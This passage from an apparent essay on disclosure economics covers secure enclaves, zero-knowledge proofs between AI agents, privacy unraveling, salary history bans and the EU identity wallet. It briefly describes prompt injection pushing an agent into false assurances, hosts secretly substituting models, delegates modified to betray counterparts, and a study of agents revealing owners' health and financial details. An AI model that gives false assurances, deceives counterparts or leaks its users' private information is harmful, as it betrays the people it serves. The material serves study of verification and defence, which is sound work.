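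AI may make such hints more valuable. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about distances between points in a plane. The Intrinsic Perspective's newsletter essay *Dumbo Could Already Fly* describes how someone then got the same result from the publicly available ChatGPT 5.5. This person told the model that a disproof was already known, asked it for a few profound ideas and had it expand on one of them. It is unclear how much the hint helped, since the model might have found the disproof without it.

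An enclave reduces this leak but does not remove it. To interest an investor, the inventor has to say roughly what the invention does, but until there is a deal, a rival can't be sure the description is true. A completed deal reveals more, because anyone who hears of a large payment can infer that the invention convinced the investor's delegate. Schlegel and Sun make a similar point about takeovers when they say that if an oil company wants to buy your house, there is probably oil underneath.

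### Agents that forget

Schlegel and Sun approach the paradox by relaxing game theory's usual assumption that players remember everything they have seen and done. In *Conditional Recall*, they imagine a pill that erases chosen memories and study how games change when a player can take it.

The pill offers another way to sell a secret. The buyer pays an intermediary, then inspects the secret. If the buyer likes it, the seller gets the money. If not, the buyer takes the pill and gets a refund. The buyer can also require the seller to take a pill, so the seller cannot sell the secret again.

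This works only under strong assumptions. The other players must see the buyer take the pill, and the buyer must be unable to recover the lost memory. Each player can use the pill only once and must remember having taken it. Software can delete what it has learned, but Schlegel and Sun note that an ordinary program could keep a hidden copy. They therefore rely on enclaves to make the forgetting credible, so weaknesses in the hardware also weaken their solution.

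Deletion also has a drawback. If the investor's delegate turns down a good battery and the enclave then erases the negotiation, the investor cannot find out what went wrong.

Forgetting can benefit the party that forgets, even when it harms the person whose information is forgotten. The software licence from the earlier section, worth between €0 and €1,200 a year to each customer, shows this when it is sold two years in a row. A seller that remembers who bought in the first year can charge them more in the second, and some customers delay buying because they anticipate this. In the equilibrium that Schlegel and Sun describe, the seller charges €360 in the first year, then €720 to those who bought and €360 to those who did not, and earns €540 per customer over the two years. A seller that provably forgets its customers charges €600 each year and earns €600 per customer over the same period,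 but the customers' average gain falls from €390 to €300.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has taken up the idea. Its plan for a research programme, *Scaling Trust* (2026), lists "verifiable forgetting" among the new kinds of contract that AI agents could make. For example, a borrower could show a lender their financial history and know that the lender no longer had it after deciding whether to lend.

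### How language models respond to evidence of safety

In Stephenson and colleagues' model, the inventor's delegate reveals everything inside a secure enclave and nothing outside one. A language model runs the same way in both places, so it has to rely on the text it receives to tell where it is. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) reports an ARIA-funded experiment on how models use such evidence.

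In an earlier test, Bottazzi and Park had language models play *Diplomacy*, a board game about making and breaking alliances, and let some of the models negotiate under enclave rules. They expected the protected players to form more alliances, but those players exchanged fewer messages and formed fewer and weaker alliances. Bottazzi and Park suspected that the models had not recognized that they were safe, and this gave the researchers a reason to investigate further.

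In the main experiment, each of ten models acted for an inventor and answered one message from an investor's delegate, which asked for full technical details. The prompt summarised the argument of *NDAI Agreements*, including its warning that real enclaves are imperfect, and told the model to balance progress towards a deal against the risk of leaks. There were four versions:

- The prompt said that the model was not in an enclave and that its messages might leak.
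- The prompt said that the model was in an enclave.
- The prompt said so, and the model had to run an attestation check, which passed.
- The prompt said so, and the check failed.

Bottazzi and Park used ten inventions and ran each combination five times, for a total of 2,000 runs. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored how much of the invention each reply gave away. The average scores, as percentages, were:

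| Model | Told there is no enclave | Told there is an enclave | Check passes | Check fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 59 | 89 | 93 | 44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31 | 53 | 79 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 | 24 | 64 | 9 |
| Grok 4 | 20 | 41 | 60 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 15 | 23 | 45 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 32 | 44 | 36 | 11 |
| Grok 3 | 17 | 18 | 28 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 19 | 21 | 25 | 13 |
| GPT-4o | 63 | 75 | 22 | 1 |
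| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29 | 57 | 16 | 1 |
| Average | 30 | 45 | 47 | 9 |

All ten models disclosed less after a failed check, even less than when the prompt had openly said there was no enclave. This is sensible, because a false claim of security suggests that someone is trying to steal the invention.

A passed check had mixed effects, with seven models disclosing more and three disclosing less. Almost all of the effect on GPT-5.2 came from the bare claim of an enclave, whereas Grok 3 responded only to the check. Bottazzi and Park conclude that models reliably detect danger signals but cannot reliably verify safety, which these deals require them to do.

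The first half of that conclusion seems too generous. Even with an explicit warning in the prompt that messages might leak, the models disclosed 30% of the invention on average, and GPT-4o disclosed 63%. In the theory, the investor gets anything disclosed under those conditions without paying for it. The models reacted strongly to a failed check but much less to a plain warning.

The second half depends partly on which models are in the sample. Across all the models, a passed check raised average disclosure from 45% to 47%. Without GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, it would have raised it from 39% to 54%. Both models disclosed nothing in at least half of their runs after a passed check. They may have treated the result as unreliable, or they may have handled the check badly and never properly answered the investor. Newer models might do better.

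Low disclosure after a passed check is not always a mistake, since each model wrote only one reply and a careful negotiator might hold details back for later rounds. No model was in an enclave, and the "attestation" was a few lines of text that any dishonest host could have produced. Bottazzi and Park ran the test outside an enclave partly to save money. A real enclave would also have hidden the replies they wanted to score.

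An inventor may not need a delegate that can judge whether its surroundings are safe, because the inventor's own software could check the attestation from outside and send the design into the enclave only if the check passed. The delegate would then never hold the design in an unsafe environment, so the inventor could instruct it to disclose everything. This would work only if the delegate followed that instruction, and GPT-5.2 was the only model in the experiment to disclose more than 80% of the invention under any condition.

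## AI agents that exchange zero-knowledge proofs

The language models in the enclave experiment had to judge whether a security claim was believable. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) describes a working system in which ordinary software does these checks. In the test case, one AI agent at a trading firm prepares an order for a client, and a second agent, responsible for risk, has to confirm that the order is within the client's $10 million limit but does not need to know the exact amount, $7.35 million.

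The first agent could tell the second that the order is within the limit, but that would be cheap talk, which the second agent cannot verify. An attacker could also hide instructions in something the first agent reads (*prompt injection*) to make it give a false assurance, but this attack cannot make it produce a valid proof of a false statement.

### From request to log

A small program called the gateway, which contains no language model, runs the check:

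1. The firm's governance team signs a list of permitted statements, such as "the order is at most $10 million". Agents cannot add to the list, because a compromised agent could add a much higher limit and then comply with it.
2. The gateway issues a fresh request, which names the statement, the order and the two agents, and includes a number that it never uses again.
3. A program next to the firm's records fetches the amount and commits to it, which fixes the amount without revealing it.
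4. The same program makes a zero-knowledge proof that the committed amount is within the limit.
5. The gateway checks the proof, and the risk agent learns only that the order may go ahead.
6. The gateway records the result in a log that never contains the amount. Each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the previous one, which exposes any later change.

The proof works because anyone can do simple arithmetic on these commitments without opening them. The gateway subtracts the committed amount from $10 million and gets a commitment to the remainder, here $2.65 million. The prover then shows that both the hidden amount and the hidden remainder lie between zero and about $43 million, the largest amount the format allows. An order of $12.5 million would leave a remainder of −$2.5 million, for which nobody could feasibly make a valid proof.

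The proof is also tied to the details of the request, so an agent cannot reuse it for another order. In Gopalakrishna's tests, the system rejected reused proofs, altered proofs and unsigned additions to the list.

### What cheap proofs change

A proof for a single range took 6.2 milliseconds to make and 1.0 millisecond to check on one ordinary processor core, and was 608 bytes long. The order needs two ranges, so the full proof may take about 12 milliseconds to make. If a core rents for €0.05 an hour, a euro pays for about six million full proofs.

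In the earlier model, drug firms worth less than twice the cost of proof stayed silent. Almost no firm would stay silent for that reason if computation were the only cost, but someone still has to run the drug trial or inspect the van, and then sign the result. A zero-knowledge proof reduces the harm from rivals learning too much, but it does not hide that a check took place. Gopalakrishna notes that a burst of checks on order limits would reveal that a client is trading.

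Another obstacle is that the common protocols for connecting agents have no standard place for a proof. Gopalakrishna added a place for proofs to two of them, the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent. Until such an addition becomes standard, a delegate that offers no proof may simply lack the software to send one, so its silence need not mean that its principal is hiding something.

### A valid proof about the wrong number

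The proof shows that the committed number is within the limit, but not that it matches the firm's records. If the real order is for $12.5 million and a compromised program commits to $7.35 million, the proof is still valid and the order goes ahead. Gopalakrishna calls this the *source-integrity gap* and considers it a more serious limitation than the computation that proofs require.

A delegate that can choose the number can "prove" any statement on the list, so its proofs are, in the terms of the disclosure models, cheap talk, like the claims of van sellers who have no certificates. This is an inference from the models, which assume that evidence is true.

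The gap narrows if the proof program runs next to the database, so that the agent never handles the amount, and the database signs the commitment. But a remote counterpart still can't tell which program made the commitment. Gopalakrishna therefore runs the proof program in a secure enclave and ties the proof and the enclave's attestation to each other. The attestation includes a fingerprint of the commitment and the request, so nobody can attach it to a different number. The proof depends on a fingerprint of the attestation, so nobody can present the proof with a different attestation. The governance team's signed list also specifies which program may make the proof.

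So far Gopalakrishna has tested this only with a mock attestation authority, whose signing key anyone could work out. The test shows that the steps work together and that the gateway rejects mismatched documents, but not that the arrangement is secure. With real hardware, a dishonest firm could use an attack like TEE.fail to extract attestation keys and vouch for a false number.

An honest program in a sound enclave may also receive false data. Enclaves of the kind Gopalakrishna plans to use have no network connection, so the records reach them through an untrusted computer. The program therefore needs an encrypted connection to the database and a built-in way to verify the database's identity. Even then, the proof depends on the record being accurate, just as the tenant had to trust the energy supplier's meter.

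### How the list decides what comes out

Gopalakrishna treats the signed list as a security measure. When the two sides have different interests, the list would also determine how much private information comes out. This is an inference from the disclosure models, worked through in the following example.

Suppose delegates sell used bus batteries. Each battery retains between 0% and 100% of its original capacity, with every figure equally likely, and is worth €100 per percentage point. Every delegate has a signed test result, buyers know this, and they pay the value they expect. The table shows prices under four lists of permitted statements:

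| Statements on the list | 10% battery | 40% battery | 60% battery | 90% battery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €5,000 | €5,000 | €5,000 | €5,000 |
| "At least 50%" | €2,500 | €2,500 | €7,500 | €7,500 |
| "At least 25%", "at least 50%", "at least 75%" | €1,250 | €3,750 | €6,250 | €8,750 |
| "At least" any figure | €1,000 | €4,000 | €6,000 | €9,000 |

In the last row, each delegate proves the highest figure it can, and buyers read it as the exact capacity, as they did with Grossman's boxes of apples. In the third row, the delegate with the 60% battery proves "at least 50%". Buyers infer that it could not prove "at least 75%", so they pay €6,250, the average value of batteries between 50% and 75%. The owner of a 74% battery gets the same price, €1,150 less than the battery is worth, and cannot prove that it is worth more. With a single threshold, buyers learn only whether a battery meets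 it.

A few statements reveal most of the information. The typical gap between price and value is about €2,900 with no list, €1,400 with one threshold and €700 with three.

A short list protects the remaining information because buyers cannot penalize a delegate for not proving more. The suppliers in an earlier section gained by proving only that their quality was at least 0.2, but the client could undo this by insisting on exact proof. If "at least 0.2" were the only statement on the list, the client could not insist on more. This protection disappears if sellers can prove the fact another way. If they may also show the test result itself, the owner of a 100% battery will do so, and unraveling starts again.

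The party asking for proof could also exploit a long list. If the risk agent could name any limit, it could start with $5 million and keep halving the remaining range, treating each refusal as a "no". Thirty answers would reveal the size of any order up to $10 million to the nearest cent, and the gateway could provide them in under half a second.

Economists who study certifiers, such as laboratories and rating agencies, have examined who benefits from short and long lists. In *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, Lizzeri (1999) found that a monopoly certifier may do best by revealing only whether quality meets a minimum standard, while competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. In *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) conclude that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose the test, and that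 a planner could make the market more efficient by raising the standard.

A certifier may also earn more from a longer list. *Selling Evidence Bit by Bit* (Haghpanah, Lin and Siegel, 2026) gives an example, recast here in euros. A plot of land is worth €100,000 if the ground can support a house and nothing otherwise. Nobody knows whether it can, but the chance is 75%. An engineer sells reports on the ground, and land buyers can't see which reports the owner has bought.

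If buyers expect no report, the plot sells for €75,000 without one. A good report would add €25,000, and the owner has a 75% chance of getting it, so the engineer can be sure of a sale only at a price below €18,750. The engineer can earn more by splitting the report in two. Suppose the ground is sound if it has no sinkholes or if it is well compacted, and each of these has an even chance. If buyers expect no reports, either report has a 50% chance of adding €25,000, so it is worth €12,500 to the owner. If buyers expect one report, a plot without a good report sells for €50,000. There is a 25% chance that the first report is bad and the second is good, which would raise the price to €100,000, so the second report is also worth €12,500. The engineer can sell both for almost €25,000 in total. Haghpanah and colleagues show that the engineer's best strategy is to keep splitting the evidence, and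 that in the limit the reports reveal the asset's full value.

Buyers sometimes learn more from a pass/fail label than from exact certificates. Suppose owners know their batteries' capacity, but a laboratory charges €4,500 to certify it. With exact certificates, only owners of batteries above 90% would pay. If the laboratory certified only "at least 50%", a pass would raise the price from €2,500 to €7,500, so every owner of a battery above 50% could profitably pay. The typical gap between price and value would then be about €1,400, compared with €2,500 under exact certificates. *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2018) studies this effect and contrasts two US energy labels. The voluntary Energy Star shows only that a product meets a standard, while the compulsory EnergyGuide gives exact figures.

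In Gopalakrishna's main setting, both agents belong to one organisation, which can write the list itself. Agents acting for different firms would first have to agree on a list. A seller with a 60% battery would want the single threshold at 50%, while a seller with a 40% battery would want it lower.

### Judgments, goals and preferences

Gopalakrishna's method covers statements that reduce to arithmetic or set membership. It cannot prove that a message is suitable for a client, because that takes judgment. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, examine claims that depend on an outside source, such as a physician's opinion or a laboratory test. They prove that no zero-knowledge method works for all such claims, even if the verifier has much more time than the original computation took.

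One of their examples is a company that has designed a drug molecule and wants to prove that it passes certain tests without revealing its structure. Suppose no molecule passes them all. A dishonest company could pick one at random, make up good results for it and otherwise follow the honest procedure. A partner who never tests that molecule sees exactly what an honest company with a successful molecule would show. To detect the fraud, the partner must have the molecule tested, which requires learning its structure.

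The result also covers debates, in which a second AI challenges the first one's claim. The proof assumes that each molecule's test results are random and unrelated to any other molecule's, so it doesn't rule out private checks when the results follow a pattern.

Signatures solve the problem. If the laboratory signs each result together with a description of what it tested, the company can prove that it holds signed results that support its claim, without showing them. The partner doesn't have to repeat the tests, but has to trust the laboratory to sign only genuine results. A physician could likewise sign answers about a patient's records, and the patient could then prove to an employer that they are fit to work at heights without revealing anything else. The employer can check that this follows from what the physician said, but the physician's judgment may still be wrong.

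There may be no such signer for an agent's goals. Clifton asks how hard it would be for an agent to prove how much it values conflict relative to peace, even if its goals were written out explicitly. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) uses the halting problem to prove that no program can always tell which of two goals a system has. For example, an agent could be written to pursue one goal until another program finishes running, then switch to a second. To know whether the agent will ever switch, a checker would have to know whether the other program ever finishes, which no general method can determine.

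*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that such limits concern the worst case, and that restricted systems may be easy to verify. A simple negotiating program with a written table of payoffs could use a range proof like Gopalakrishna's to show that its payoff from war is 0.5 or more. It would also need an attestation to show that the table determines what it does.

The principal's preferences are harder still to prove, because often no record of them exists outside the principal's head. A tenant's delegate could prove that it has signed instructions to pay at most €1,200 a month, but the tenant may be willing to pay €1,400 and have signed a lower figure to get a better deal. The software shopper who gained by proving a range faces the same difficulty, since no outside record shows what a licence is worth to them. If the tenant could not change the instructions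 or send another delegate, the signed limit would work as a commitment, and the landlord would have to accept €1,200 or lose the tenant, even if the tenant was willing to pay more.

### Is the inspected copy the one that is running?

Clifton's essay suggested that AI systems could let their counterparts inspect copies of them. When it appeared in 2022, a reader asked how anyone could verify that a copy was genuine. One of the authors replied that the case for optimism could indeed be overstated, and knew of no paper that explained how an agent could tell that it had received the other's actual code. The authors had assumed that advanced systems might find a solution that people cannot foresee. But such systems might also find unforeseen ways to deceive one another, and the author who replied did not say which side would have the advantage. Another reader proposed having a trusted third party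 sign or host the model.

The models of mutually inspecting programs from the section on war avoid this problem by assuming that each program receives the other's exact code. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) call this a strong assumption in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. They note that in practice an agent may only be able to send questions to the other side's model, without seeing its weights.

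A counterpart that has inspected a model can compute a fingerprint of its weights, but then needs evidence that the running system uses those weights. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) points out that under existing identity schemes, someone could register an agent, build a good reputation and then secretly swap the model. The paper proposes also watching for changes in behaviour.

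Customers who pay for a hosted model have a similar problem, because the host may substitute a different model. Related models often behave alike, and a host can hide the remaining differences by changing the instructions or editing the replies, as *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) explains. *CertClaim* (2026) found that existing checks either wrongly flag honest hosts that have made permitted changes or miss altered versions of the claimed model. A delegate modified to betray its counterpart only in one rare situation would probably be even harder to detect from its behaviour.

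A zero-knowledge proof could instead show that a particular model produced a particular reply. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) reports that one system takes just under 15 minutes to prove a run of a model with 13 billion weights, and that another takes 150 seconds per token (roughly a short word) for a model with 8 billion. At that rate, a 200-token reply would take more than eight hours. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes such tools as increasingly practical but still at an early stage.

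Methods that need less computation prove less or require trusted hardware. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) proposes running the declared model again on the same inputs and proving that the old and new outputs match closely enough. This proof takes less than a second, but it shows only that the prover holds two similar texts, so something else has to show that the model produced them. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), the host records intermediate results as the model runs, and the customer recomputes a selected part inside a trusted hardware enclave. This can reveal a substituted model because it would produce different numbers.

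These methods are weakest in the highest-stakes cases. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) assessed 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI models in use and found none adequate against a technically capable state that runs the model itself. Proof that one copy is genuine also would not rule out a second copy elsewhere with different instructions.

A counterpart that has checked a program has less need to identify the agent if that program controls what is at stake. The investor's delegate carried its budget into the enclave, so the inventor did not have to worry about what other copies of that delegate might do. Gopalakrishna's gateway also protects the firm only if every order has to pass through it. In the territorial dispute, the proposer could put money in an enclave as a guarantee, but it could not put its army there, so the defender would still need to know that the program it had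 inspected was the one that would decide whether to strike.

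## People with verified records, and laws that limit what may be asked

A proof about a person has to start from a record that others trust, and banks, employers, laboratories and public registers already hold many such records. In *Unraveling Privacy*, the law professor Scott Peppet (2011) argued that once people can share these records easily, they will voluntarily give up much of their privacy.

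One of Peppet's examples is a driver who let his insurer track his speed and driving habits through a monitor in his car, for a discount of up to 25%. Job applicants and tenants could already use a website to send employers and landlords a verified criminal record and eviction history. They could also add a drug test, which the company called "resume enhancement". Peppet imagined a "personal prospectus" that would hold all of a person's verified records, ready to share with one click.

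Careful drivers gain the most from a monitor, so they install one first. Unraveling then puts pressure on the rest, as it did on the van sellers. Peppet credits the judge Richard Posner with first applying this reasoning to privacy. A company installing iris scanners across the Mexican city of León was counting on similar pressure. Convicted criminals had to be scanned first, and the company expected everyone else to volunteer. One of its executives said that opting out "puts more of a flag on you" than taking part.

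### Why a right to consent protects little

Privacy scholars had mostly worried about firms that compile data on people without their knowledge, and their usual remedy was to give people control over their own data. Peppet argues that this control makes unraveling possible. If a driver had no way to release the record, the insurer could infer nothing from its absence. Clearer privacy notices don't help, because a bad driver who understands what the monitor tracks must still choose between showing a bad record and looking suspicious.

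The pressure to disclose can arise even without proof. One of Peppet's students found that another woman was telling every employer who interviewed her that she did not want children in the next five years. Employers could not verify this, but a woman who said nothing would still stand out, and the student felt forced to share or distort something private.

Peppet acknowledges the objection that reckless drivers have no right to make careful drivers pay for their accidents. As with the vans, people with good records gain what people with bad records lose. He expects this to make reform difficult because people with the best records will often be educated and affluent, and will oppose any law that stops them from using their advantage.

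Peppet also sees four limits to unraveling. Sharing records may stay expensive in some areas, since someone has to pay for the databases and answer the queries. Some people may not have the information, and cannot prove that they don't. Peppet thinks this second limit will seldom protect consumers, because an insurer knows, for example, that you know how much junk food you eat.

The receiver may also not know how bad an undisclosed fact could be. Alan Mathios found that before the United States made nutrition labels compulsory, low-fat salad dressings consistently carried them and fattier ones did not. He attributed this to shoppers having no upper limit to assume for the missing figure. But no dressing can be more than 100% fat, so shoppers may not have tried to estimate the figure at all. Peppet expects insurers to be better at such inferences, which would make it easier for firms to force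 disclosure from consumers than for consumers to force it from firms.

Finally, social norms can discourage disclosure. In a study of about 3,000 applicants to colleges that made SAT scores optional, women and African Americans were more likely than others to withhold scores, even reasonably good ones. The researchers suggested that these applicants may have seen the test as biased. Peppet doubts that such norms will protect information worth a lot of money.

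In a 2012 review for Jotwell, Frank Pasquale, another law professor, agreed with Peppet about consent but suggested making disclosure less harmful instead of trying to stop it. For example, a bad medical record matters less if insurers have to cover everyone. He also wanted the firms that demand records to become more open themselves.

*Privacy and Markets* (2025) argues that ignorance can help a market work, because buyers who know nothing about a seller's politics focus on price and quality. This is a good reason to keep political views out of a transaction, but a weaker reason to keep out a driving record, which directly affects what the insurance will cost.

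### Asking, volunteering and using

A law can forbid the receiver to ask for a fact, forbid the sender to volunteer it, or forbid the receiver to use it. Suppose half of a health insurer's customers cost it €1,000 a year on average and the other half €3,000. Every customer has taken a genetic test that shows which group they are in, and premiums equal expected costs. The table shows what each rule does if everyone obeys it and everyone stays insured:

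| Rule | Low-risk customers pay | High-risk customers pay | A similar US rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €1,000 | €3,000 | |
| The insurer may not ask for results | €1,000 | €3,000 | Employers may not ask applicants about disabilities |
| Customers may not volunteer results | €2,000 | €2,000 | Banks may not discuss their official examinations in public |
| The insurer may not use results | €2,000 | €2,000 | Health insurers may not base contracts on genetic tests |

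Unraveling makes only the ban on asking ineffective. Low-risk customers volunteer their results to get the lower premium, and the insurer charges everyone else €3,000 without asking anything.

A ban on volunteering information works in banking because the stakes are high and regulators already control much of what banks publish. If healthy banks could announce good examination results, customers might leave weaker banks that could otherwise have recovered. Peppet thinks a general ban on sharing facts about oneself would be unconstitutional in the United States. Such a ban might also fail because people find other signals. For example, some American colleges promise to ignore applicants' finances, but they can still select for wealth by favouring applicants who commit early, since those who need financial aid are less likely to do so.

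Peppet considers bans on using information the most promising kind of law. His main example is the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, which took Congress more than a decade to pass. The act does not cover life insurance, so federal law still lets a life insurer reward an applicant for a good genetic test result.

The table does not show that a ban on use can drive low-risk customers out of the market. If they will pay at most €1,800, they will not buy insurance at €2,000. The insurer then has only high-risk customers left and must charge them €3,000, so the ban leaves high-risk customers no better off and low-risk customers uninsured. Compulsory insurance or a subsidy can prevent this. The theoretical case for a ban is also mixed, since Ali and colleagues found that disclosure can leave insured people better or worse off, depending on the equilibrium.

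The act matters more as genetic testing spreads. Congress passed it before most people had access to tests, when a customer who disclosed no result might not have been tested. Suppose insurers could use results but could not tell who had taken the test. If one customer in ten had taken it, those who disclosed nothing would pay about €2,050, so a customer with a bad result could hide it at little cost. If nine in ten had taken it, those who disclosed nothing would pay about €2,820.

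### What happened when employers could not ask about pay

By June 2024, 21 US states and 21 local jurisdictions had adopted some form of ban on asking job applicants about their past salaries. The bans are meant to keep low pay in one job from leading to low pay in the next, but applicants may still volunteer the figure. In New York, New Jersey and Massachusetts, employers may also confirm a volunteered salary and use it in deciding whom to hire and what to pay.

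Agan, Cowgill and Gee (2024), in *The Gender Disclosure Gap*, surveyed American workers in 2019 and 2021, in places with and without salary history bans. They asked about recent job searches, separating cases where the employer had asked about past pay from cases where it had not. They found that 28% of workers always disclose their salary, 19% never do, and 52% do so only if asked. In an earlier report on the first survey, *Do Workers Comply with Salary History Bans?* (2020), the shares were 25%, 17% and 58%.

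By these figures, about 80% of workers would disclose their salary if every employer asked, and 28% would if none did. So the ban on asking kept many salaries private, although in theory it should have failed.

A ban on asking about salary may work less well over time. Agan and colleagues found that another 47% of workers would volunteer their salary if enough other applicants did, bringing the total to 75%. About 63% would disclose even an unflattering salary if staying silent would put them among the last 10% to do so. Between November 2019 and May 2021, the share who volunteered their salary rose by six to eight percentage points. The researchers do not claim that the bans caused this rise, and they relied on workers' own reports rather than observed applications.

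When few applicants volunteer their salary, an employer can infer little from silence. Suppose 35% of the better-paid half volunteer it and 21% of the lower-paid half do, or 28% overall. A silent applicant still has a 45% chance of being in the better-paid half. If those shares rose to 85% and 65%, the chance would fall to 30%. Employers would then have more reason to offer silent applicants less, and those applicants would have more reason to disclose their salary.

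Men volunteer their salaries more often than women do, even after the survey results are adjusted for past pay. Men also respond more to what other applicants disclose. Under a ban meant to help underpaid women, the salaries applicants disclose could therefore be mostly men's.

High pay can hurt an applicant, because an employer may decide that a well-paid person would be too expensive or would soon leave. That makes the skeptical reading of silence less obvious than it was for the vans. Still, the workers surveyed on average shared high salaries and concealed low ones, so they seem to have worried more about low offers than about seeming too expensive.

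The same economists tested employers' reactions in a field experiment, *Salary History and Employer Demand*, with hundreds of recruiters and more than 2,000 job applications. They randomly varied whether employers asked about past pay and what candidates disclosed. Recruiters drew negative conclusions about candidates who stayed silent. Well-paid candidates who disclosed their salaries got higher offers but fewer callbacks, because recruiters took past pay mainly as a sign of what other jobs the candidate could get.

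Recruiters also penalised women less than men for not disclosing their salary, because they correctly expected women to be less likely to disclose at any salary. Agan and colleagues used the results to simulate a ban. The simulated ban considerably narrowed the gap between men's and women's salary offers, but it lowered offers overall, especially for men. It did not change the ratio of men to women among candidates called back.

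Studies of the actual bans have had mixed results. Some found that wages rose, and others found that they fell. Several found that the gap between men's and women's pay narrowed, but one found that it widened. States sometimes passed other laws on pay or discrimination at the same time, which makes the effects hard to separate. Short studies may also miss the slow change in what applicants volunteer.

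Employers can also ask applicants what salary they want. In the first survey, 44% of men and 36% of women said an employer had asked this, while 28% and 23% said one had asked for their current salary, according to Agan and colleagues' online appendix. Employers can't verify the answer, but it may still indicate what the applicant earns now.

### The European digital identity wallet

The European Union plans to give its residents a standard way to share verified records. Regulation (EU) 2024/1183 requires every member state to provide a digital identity wallet, a mobile app that can hold documents such as a driving licence, a disability certificate or education records.

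The wallet must allow *selective disclosure*, so that users can show one fact from a document without the rest, such as being over 18 without the date of birth. A service that wants data from wallets must register and state which data it intends to request, and it may not ask users for anything else. Using the wallet is voluntary, and people who don't use it must not be disadvantaged in getting services or jobs.

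Selective disclosure alone does not prevent unraveling, because the receiver can still read a vague proof skeptically. The limit on requests does more to prevent it, like the short list of permitted statements for the bus batteries. If a landlord may request only proof that a tenant earns at least €3,000 a month, a tenant who provides this proof has not refused anything.

However, each service proposes its own list of the data it will request when it registers. The limit also covers only those requests, so a tenant who earns €6,000 can still email a payslip, and the landlord may then prefer that tenant to the others. Similarly, people without a wallet are protected only from having to use the app, so a landlord who accepts paper payslips can still turn away a tenant who shows no proof of income.

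The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, may restrict the use of some records even when people volunteer them. It requires personal data to be limited to what is necessary for the purpose. Gopalakrishna cites this rule as a reason for agents to exchange proofs instead of raw data. The rule binds whoever processes the data, so a landlord who keeps an unnecessary bank statement may break the law even if the applicant volunteered it. An insurer that keeps a driving record would have a better defence, because it could argue that it needs the record to set the premium.

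Member states have until 24 December 2026 to launch their wallets. By mid-September only three of the 27 had done so, according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026). Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026) reported warnings from digital rights groups that the safeguards were not ready and that the wallet could make people easier to track. In early December a senior Latvian official said practically no country would meet the deadline. The European Commission was still working on certification requirements, and the wallet was likely to launch in the first half of 2027, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026).

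### When a delegate volunteers the proof

Bans on asking about salary have worked partly because about half of workers don't disclose their pay unless an employer asks. A delegate told to get the highest possible salary may volunteer it. If its principal is well paid, the delegate could attach proof of past earnings to every application, and in New York the employer could use that proof. Delegates for people with average pay would then have a reason to do the same. This prediction extrapolates from how people behave, and a principal who valued privacy could tell a delegate not to disclose past earnings.

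It may also be unclear what counts as asking. A standard application format with an optional field for proof of earnings would work much like a question, even if no employer mentioned salary. Regulators would have to decide whether a delegate that fills in the field has volunteered the information. But requests between programs can leave a record, so illegal questions may be easier to detect than in an interview.

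A ban on using a fact applies no matter how the employer receives proof of it, but an employer whose language model has read an applicant's past salary cannot easily show that the model ignored it. The employer could instead run a filter that deletes forbidden facts before the model reads the application, and use an attestation to show that the filter was running. The model might still infer the deleted facts from the rest of the application, much as the model in Alavi and Nozari's experiment inferred shoppers' budgets.

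Agents may also reveal facts that nobody decided to disclose. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) found that 34.6% of the agents on a social platform had revealed sensitive information about their owners, including their health and finances, that was not in the agents' public settings. These agents were posting in public rather than negotiating deals, so the figure may not carry over to markets. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) notes that personal agents increasingly have access to email, calendars and purchase histories, from which they may infer facts their users never stated.

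Pasquale and Carter (2025), in *Agentizing Privacy Preferences Without Privatizing Data Protection Policy*, hope that delegates will protect privacy by automatically rejecting terms their users would object to. They worry that firms that profit from data will promote their own lenient delegates, and they suggest licensing delegates or legally requiring them to serve their users' interests. But loyalty alone would not stop unraveling, because a careful driver's loyal delegate would volunteer the driving record to benefit the driver.

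Pasquale and Carter also point out that a user may sensibly let a banking app track their other apps in exchange for a small discount, but that if enough users do this, the bank gains far more than it paid for. They suggest that firms pay people at least 66% of the expected value of their data. This would divide the profits more evenly but also give people another reason to disclose.

California already forbids businesses to discriminate against customers for exercising their privacy rights. Pasquale and Carter also propose stopping firms from cutting off existing customers who reject new data terms. Those customers could keep the service, but a firm could still charge them more.

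A rule against charging more for silence would, in effect, also ban insurers from using good test results. In the genetic-test example, the rule would keep the premium for silent customers at €2,000. If the insurer charged €1,000 to everyone who proved a low risk, only high-risk customers would stay silent, and the insurer would lose €1,000 a year on each of them. Since it couldn't raise their premium, it would have to stop giving discounts for good results to break even.

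## How people and language models read silence in experiments

Private information unravels only if the other side treats silence as bad news. It is hard to check whether people do this in everyday markets. Many restaurants don't post their hygiene grades unless they have to, but that may be because customers already know the restaurant or because posting has drawbacks that outsiders can't see. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) therefore tests the inference in a laboratory game without these complications.

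### A game with five secret numbers

The game is much like the market for vans. A computer draws a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and shows it to the sender. The sender must either report this exact number or say nothing. The receiver then guesses the number, in steps of one half.

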